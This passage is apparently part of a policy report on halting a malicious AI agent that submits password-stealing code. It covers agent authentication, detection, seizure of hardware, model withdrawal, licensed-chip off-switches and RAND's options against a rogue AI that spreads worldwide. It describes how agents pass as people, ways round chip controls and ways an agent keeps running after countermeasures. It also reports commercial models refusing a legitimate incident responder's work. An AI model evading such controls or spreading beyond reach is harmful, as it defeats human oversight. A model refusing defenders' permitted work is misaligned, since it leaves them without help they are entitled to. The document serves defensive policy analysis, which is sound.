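The operator of the example agent could therefore sign every malicious submission and buy a new domain name whenever the code-hosting site blocked the old one. To keep the agent out, the site would have to accept only agents whose addresses it already trusted. An honest developer with a new agent would then have to wait for approval.

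Somebody could also steal an honest company's signing key. The company can remove the stolen key from the directory, but the protocol has no way to revoke it immediately. Websites keep accepting it until their stored copies of the directory expire, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's example.

A request's signature doesn't have to cover its content, so anyone who captured a signed request could send different code to the same site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A code-hosting site could prevent this reuse by accepting only signatures that cover the submitted code.

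### Who used it in 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, found that only one of the 30 agents it examined, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six explicitly presented themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home connection.

Google's *Changelog* recorded in May that some of its agents were starting to use the protocol. Search Engine Land reported that Google did not yet sign every request and advised websites to also keep checking network addresses. The guide *web-bot-auth* lists Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and the hosting company Vercel as services that can verify signatures.

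The protocol is not yet an internet standard. According to the same guide, the working group's specifications were due for review by April 30, 2026, but in September the protocol was still a working-group draft.

These early users are mostly large companies that a victim could already contact, but their signatures still help by identifying which company to ask. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* points out that many agents browse through a remote service on behalf of that service's customers. If the service signs the agents' requests, a website that blocks its signature blocks all of those customers, so the website would do better to ask the service to suspend the customer responsible. An agent running on its operator's own hardware might not use such a service, and its operator can choose not to sign its requests.

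### Agents that pass as people

A site that admits only signed agents still has to recognise the unsigned ones. Fayolle and colleagues ran six web agents on test sites protected by common defences, including puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. Some agents got past every defence, but all six left technical traces that distinguished them from people. Settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

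*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students who used a test site to book flights, shop and post on a forum. Cloudflare detected one of the agents. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements detected all seven and made almost no errors. But the researchers trained and tested it on the same seven agents, and warn that future agents may behave more like people.

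Other classifiers did worse. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), three classifiers that sorted visitors into humans and bots misclassified 30% to 39% of AI agents as human. A fourth caught every agent but relied on coincidental features, such as missing scroll events. The study traced the useful signals to the software that controls the browser, not to the language model. Agents that use open-weight models should therefore be no harder to detect than those that use closed models, but a malicious operator can change the browser software.

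Even a good detector can block far more people than agents. Suppose a site receives 100,000 submissions a day from people and 100 from malicious agents. A detector that catches 70% of the agents' submissions and wrongly flags 1% of the people's would block 70 submissions from agents and 1,000 from people. The site could reduce the harm from these errors by asking for further proof instead of rejecting flagged submissions.

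The example agent may submit changes with an access key through an interface meant for programs instead of a browser, as many honest developers do. The site would then have no mouse movements to measure. It would have to judge the account by its history and the code it submits, or require a browser for some steps, such as opening the account.

### Checks on everyone, and anonymous users

A service doesn't have to detect agents if it asks every user for the same proof of identity. Alan Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, suggests that review sites might require this proof for every review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Someone could still pay people to post reviews under their own names, but the site might notice an unusual number of reviews from the same identities.

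If the code-hosting site required proof of identity for every submission, the example operator would need a false identity or an accomplice. But the rule would also exclude volunteers who have lawful reasons to hide their names. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. A site could limit these harms by requiring proof only for risky steps, such as a newcomer's first change to a widely used project.

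Anonymous tokens might make even that unnecessary. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a proposal called Private Access Control Tokens, which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A website that already knows a user would issue tokens to the user's browser. As TechSpot explains, the browser could then show a token to other websites to prove that a person is involved, or that an agent is acting for one, without revealing who the person is. At the announcement, the system had no working version or confirmed timetable.

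A token would not show that its holder is honest, so the example operator, who is a real person, could obtain tokens legitimately. But if issuers gave each person only a few tokens, it would be harder for the operator to run 25 accounts at once.

### The power of large intermediaries

If websites admit only approved agents, whoever keeps the list gains considerable power. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but objects that the current system makes Cloudflare the gatekeeper. An honest developer that Cloudflare refused to recognise could lose access to many sites at once.

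The protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper, because any website can check signatures and keep its own list. But a small site may not have the staff to judge thousands of agents, so it may use the list its content-delivery network provides.

Chan thinks private companies will build most of the systems that agents need, because users want agents they can control and websites want to keep out spam. He sees a clear need for governments only in giving these systems a way to check official identity documents. Otherwise, he recommends that governments monitor whether the systems are secure, compatible with one another and fair to agents. A company could secretly exempt some agents from its checks, for example, and would have a motive to do so if it sold agents itself. If monitoring revealed such problems, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to agree on standards, or set up public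 institutions.

Chan's argument from incentives is weaker when most of the harm falls on people outside the company. A code-hosting site loses some trust when it distributes password-stealing code, but the people whose passwords are stolen suffer most of the harm. Chan accepts that companies have less reason to guard against widespread failures and sees a stronger case for government involvement in those cases. One of his examples is a circuit breaker, a rule for temporarily restricting agents in an emergency. The US Securities and Exchange Commission standardised such rules for stock trading after the 1987 crash.

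During a wave of password-stealing submissions, a circuit breaker could make code-hosting sites hold all changes from new accounts for a day. This would contain the example agent's new accounts even if nobody knew who ran it or where it was running. It would also delay urgent security fixes from honest newcomers, so maintainers would need a way to release individual changes after reviewing them.

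## Agents on hardware their operator owns

Holding back submissions from new accounts protects software projects, but the agent keeps running on the computer in its operator's home. To halt the agent, somebody has to get to that computer or disable it remotely. The police can seize the computer once they know where it is. Other proposals target the supply of models, the chips that run them or, in an extreme emergency, the internet and the power grid.

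### Finding and seizing the computer

Three companies hold the records that lead to the example operator: the code-hosting site, the company that rents out the address and the operator's access provider. In the United States, investigators could follow the trail like this:

1. They ask each company to preserve its records as soon as they identify it. No general American law makes access providers keep a record of who had which address, so the logs may soon disappear.
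2. A prosecutor sends each company a subpoena, which can demand basic subscriber details without a judge's approval.
3. Investigators check who uses the connection, since the subscriber may be the operator's parent, landlord or neighbour.
4. They ask a judge for a search warrant, and have to show probable cause to believe that the home contains evidence of a crime.
5. The police search the home within 14 days of getting the warrant and take the computer away to examine it.

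If each company takes ten days to answer, the checks and the application take another ten, and the police search the home a week later, the agent runs for 47 more days. At 20 submissions a day, it sends 940 more malicious changes in that time. American law lets companies hand over records without a subpoena in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but stolen passwords would rarely qualify. In the meantime, the code-hosting site can quietly hold the agent's submissions for review instead of closing its account. This protects the projects and gives the operator less reason to suspect an investigation.

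Unplugging the computer halts the agent even if encryption keeps the police from reading the disk. To get the evidence as well, they need to reach the machine while it is unlocked. In 2013, FBI agents arresting Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, distracted him in a San Francisco library and took his laptop while it was still open.

An operator who has hidden a backup of the agent program can restart it on another computer after the search. The police therefore also need to look for spare machines, access keys and wallets. If they arrest the operator, a judge can restrict the operator's use of computers as a condition of release.

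### Computers in another country

An American search warrant has no force abroad, so if the operator lives in another country, investigators have to ask the authorities there for help, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Officials in both countries review the request, and the conduct often has to be a crime in both. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests sent to the United States took an average of about ten months.

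The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, speeds up the preservation of data and provides a 24-hour network of contacts, but investigators usually still need a separate request to obtain the data. An operator can add to the delay by routing the agent's traffic through relays in several countries, each of which may require its own request. Some governments may also refuse to help. Russia and China don't extradite their own citizens, although their police could still choose to seize the computer.

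Since December 2016, American judges have been able to authorise remote searches of computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means. With a warrant, investigators would still need a security flaw or a mistake by the operator to get into the computer. If the computer turned out to be in another country, the search could violate that country's sovereignty.

### Cleaning up hijacked machines

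The quickest way to stop an agent on a hijacked machine is usually to notify the machine's owner, who can remove the program or close the port without a court's permission. If there are too many owners to reach, a court can authorise the police to clean up the machines remotely. In April 2021, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a court order to delete web shells, small programs that give attackers remote control, from hundreds of American servers running Microsoft's email software. The FBI didn't ask the owners first. It also didn't repair the flaw that had let the attackers in, so an agent removed in a similar operation could return the same way.

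### Withdrawing the model from repositories

When nobody can find the computer, the developer or the hosting site can still remove the model's download page. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the open-weight model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that people had already downloaded the model and reposted it. Its licence allowed this, and inference providers later sold access to the copies.

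Hosting sites have the same difficulty when they act against a developer's wishes. In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. The instructions for a popular program that runs models on home computers then directed users to copies elsewhere.

Speed matters because a single person can undo a withdrawal. If each person who downloads a model has a 0.5% chance of posting it again, independently of the others, then:

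chance that at least one copy reappears = 1 − 0.995^n

Here n is the number of people who downloaded the model before the withdrawal. With 20 downloads the chance is about 10%, but with 1,000 it is over 99%. A popular model can pass 1,000 downloads long before anyone connects it to a harmful agent.

Even removing every public copy of a model does not halt an agent already running on it. The weights are an ordinary file on the operator's disk, and the software that runs them doesn't need to contact the repository again. If Hugging Face deleted the example agent's model, the agent would keep submitting code.

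Withdrawing a model mainly affects people who don't have it yet, since anyone who takes a copy from an unfamiliar site has to worry that somebody has tampered with it. Withdrawal may work better against a little-known version retrained for crime, because fewer people have copies.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Chip makers could build processors that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this permission an operating licence. A security module on the chip would check for a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator and block the chip if it found none.

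An attacker who defeated that one module could unlock the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, throughout each chip. Every block controls some minor but essential function, such as part of the chip's addition circuits, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its function doesn't work.
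2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its circuits, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the function stops until the owner gets another licence.

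The authoriser can halt a chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown, shielded place. If licences lasted a day, an agent on such a chip would stop within about a day of the last approval.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips with 1,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10^12 licences. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 10^−26.

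The circuits would take up little space. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie designed the system to resist a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A criminal with one chip would find the system very hard to defeat physically, but could get around it with a stolen authorisation key. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the keys. The keys would also need secure backups, because losing all of them would permanently disable the chips.

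The licensing scheme is still only a design. CNAS found many of the necessary features on existing chips, including some that keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, but concluded that they couldn't yet withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. More than two and a half years later, in September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the scheme as a proposal whose underlying technology needed to be made more secure.

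### Chips already sold and home computers

Operating licences would do little about the computers that people own now.

| Operator's hardware | What it would take for a missing licence to stop it |
|---|---|
| Future data-centre chip with security blocks | A rule that such chips need licences, and an authoriser who knows which chip to refuse |
| Data-centre chip already sold | Suitable security features on the chip, and new firmware |
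| Gaming graphics card | Licensing on consumer products, which CNAS would consider in limited form if governments restricted their export |
| Ordinary processor in a home computer | Neither CNAS nor Petrie proposes licences for it |

Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), proposes adding licensing to existing AI chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Petrie estimates that chips with certain fairly common security features could support this within a year. A chip maker could install the update before export, but an operator who already has the chip has a strong incentive not to install it. Petrie also warns that firmware controls may have a single weak point that a skilled attacker could exploit. New chips with security blocks would take years to design and manufacture,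 and replacing the old chips would take even longer.

An authoriser also has to find the right chip. In the example, the code-hosting site has an account and a rented address, neither of which reveals a chip's serial number. CNAS accepts that licensing would need a system for tracking who owns data-centre chips, and inspections in some cases. If investigators had already traced the operator, they could use the ownership record to have the chip's licence refused, even if the chip were in a country whose police wouldn't seize the machine. That would be an advantage over a search warrant, but refusing the licence would also stop any harmless work on the chip.

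Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models instead of whole chips. A regulator could then refuse to license a model known to be dangerous. But an operator could easily evade a list of forbidden models by retraining one to change its weights slightly. A list of approved models would be harder to evade, but would require permission for every harmless experiment on a licensed chip.

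Barnett proposes restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. More operators would then depend on a cloud host, but the proposal wouldn't affect chips that small buyers already have or agents whose models run on a gaming card.

### Extreme options against a rogue AI

If an AI system had spread to machines around the world and threatened human survival, a government might consider measures far too extreme to use against a password thief. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but notes that they would probably be better whenever the authorities can identify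 specific targets.

One option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Others, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find and delete its copies. A government could run a hunter on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on hacked devices. But tight controls might make a hunter lose to an opponent without any, and loosening them might let it become a second rogue AI. Vermeer considers these programs more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. They would also have to break into every machine they cleaned, including computers in private homes.

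A shutdown of the internet could keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The largest backbone networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach. The US government would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the root servers, which stand at the top of the domain name system, could shut them down. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead of names.
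- Governments could disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, because each copy would keep running on its own machine. People would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would also lose their connections.

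The last option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long. A metal-clad building without windows would reduce that to about 50 volts. Nobody knows how many computers would survive, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

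One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land, a government would need:

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Other nuclear powers could mistake the nuclear detonations for a first strike and retaliate. The electromagnetic pulses would also damage the power and communications networks that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI might survive on shielded machines. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

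He argues that governments should plan a joint response before a crisis, because coordinated local and national action is more promising than one country's attempt to act on the whole world. He also thinks they should prioritize prevention, since none of the three options is likely to work reliably.

### The case for not releasing dangerous models

One form of prevention is to keep the weights of dangerous models private. Barnett argues that if somebody publishes or steals the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, it may become effectively impossible to stop people from running it, because governments would have to monitor every small group of chips that could run it.

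Deciding later to delete a model might not help, because developers make many copies during training and even the largest open models fit on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a government that had deleted every copy still couldn't prove it to a rival. He concludes that never training such a model would be far easier than containing it afterwards.

His category includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help build one that could, or become dangerous after modification. Nobody knows in advance exactly where these thresholds lie, so he recommends acting early. But a cautious regulator who acts early could restrict many models that would never have caused a catastrophe.

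The example agent is a weaker reason for restricting open-weight releases. It needs only a model that can write plausible bug fixes and a function that steals passwords, and people already have such models on their disks. Its operator could keep using one of them even if the next release were restricted. The restriction might still prevent a later agent from finding security flaws that today's open models miss.

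### Defenders who need their own copy

Open-weight models are dependable for defenders for the same reasons that they are hard to take away from criminals. When Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 intrusion, its staff first tried leading models through commercial services. The Stack quotes the company as saying that the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained large numbers of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

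Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. SC Media reports that Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the company's account of its own work, and Hugging Face has an interest in showing the value of open models because it hosts them. The disclosure is good evidence that an open model helped reconstruct the attack, but weaker evidence that the model was needed to stop it. It says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, though in the passage that The Stack quotes, Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 specifically with the forensic analysis. The attack came from OpenAI's closed models, so withholding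 open weights would not have prevented it.

Developers of closed models can reduce the problem by giving selected defenders a version with fewer safeguards. Perez recounts that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. A company outside the group would still face refusals in the middle of an attack. Members could lose access without warning, as they did when Anthropic withdrew the model in June 2026. Nobody could have withdrawn a copy of GLM 5.2 from Hugging Face's machines in this way.

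### How much delay withholding buys

Keeping a model private delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. Commey notes that a state agency or an organised criminal group may steal the weights, train an imitation on a closed model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Open models were only months behind closed ones by 2025 estimates, so one developer's restraint might not delay such groups for long. Volunteer maintainers and small companies often lack these options, so withholding a model could hold back defenders more than skilled attackers.

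Commey expresses this as a mathematical model. For each group:

share of the benefit that immediate release adds after t years = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes if the developer withholds the model, and the formula gives the chance that it still has none after t years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year release has added about 39% of the model's full benefit for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic criminals have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so their λ is close to zero and release adds nearly all of the benefit.

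The claim that withholding a model causes little delay is convincing when the operator is a well-funded spy agency, but not when the operator relies on free downloads. If the example operator is an ordinary criminal who picked a model from a public list, withholding a better one could delay that person for years. Commey does not conclude that release is preferable. The study's starting values are assumptions, and each of its four release policies comes out best under some of them. The extra misuse by opportunists and the harm from being unable to recall the weights can outweigh the benefit to defenders.

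The claim also depends on what other developers do. If each expects the others to release, each can argue that holding back alone is pointless, even when a joint restriction would cause a real delay. Barnett therefore wants international restrictions and suggests building them around a US-China agreement.

One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. This gives the defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. On Commey's assumptions, the chance of that is:

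P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and the head start lasts six months, P is about 74%. If they need a year on average, P falls to 32%. If another developer ended the head start after two months by publishing a comparable model, even the faster defenders would have only a 45% chance of being ready in time.
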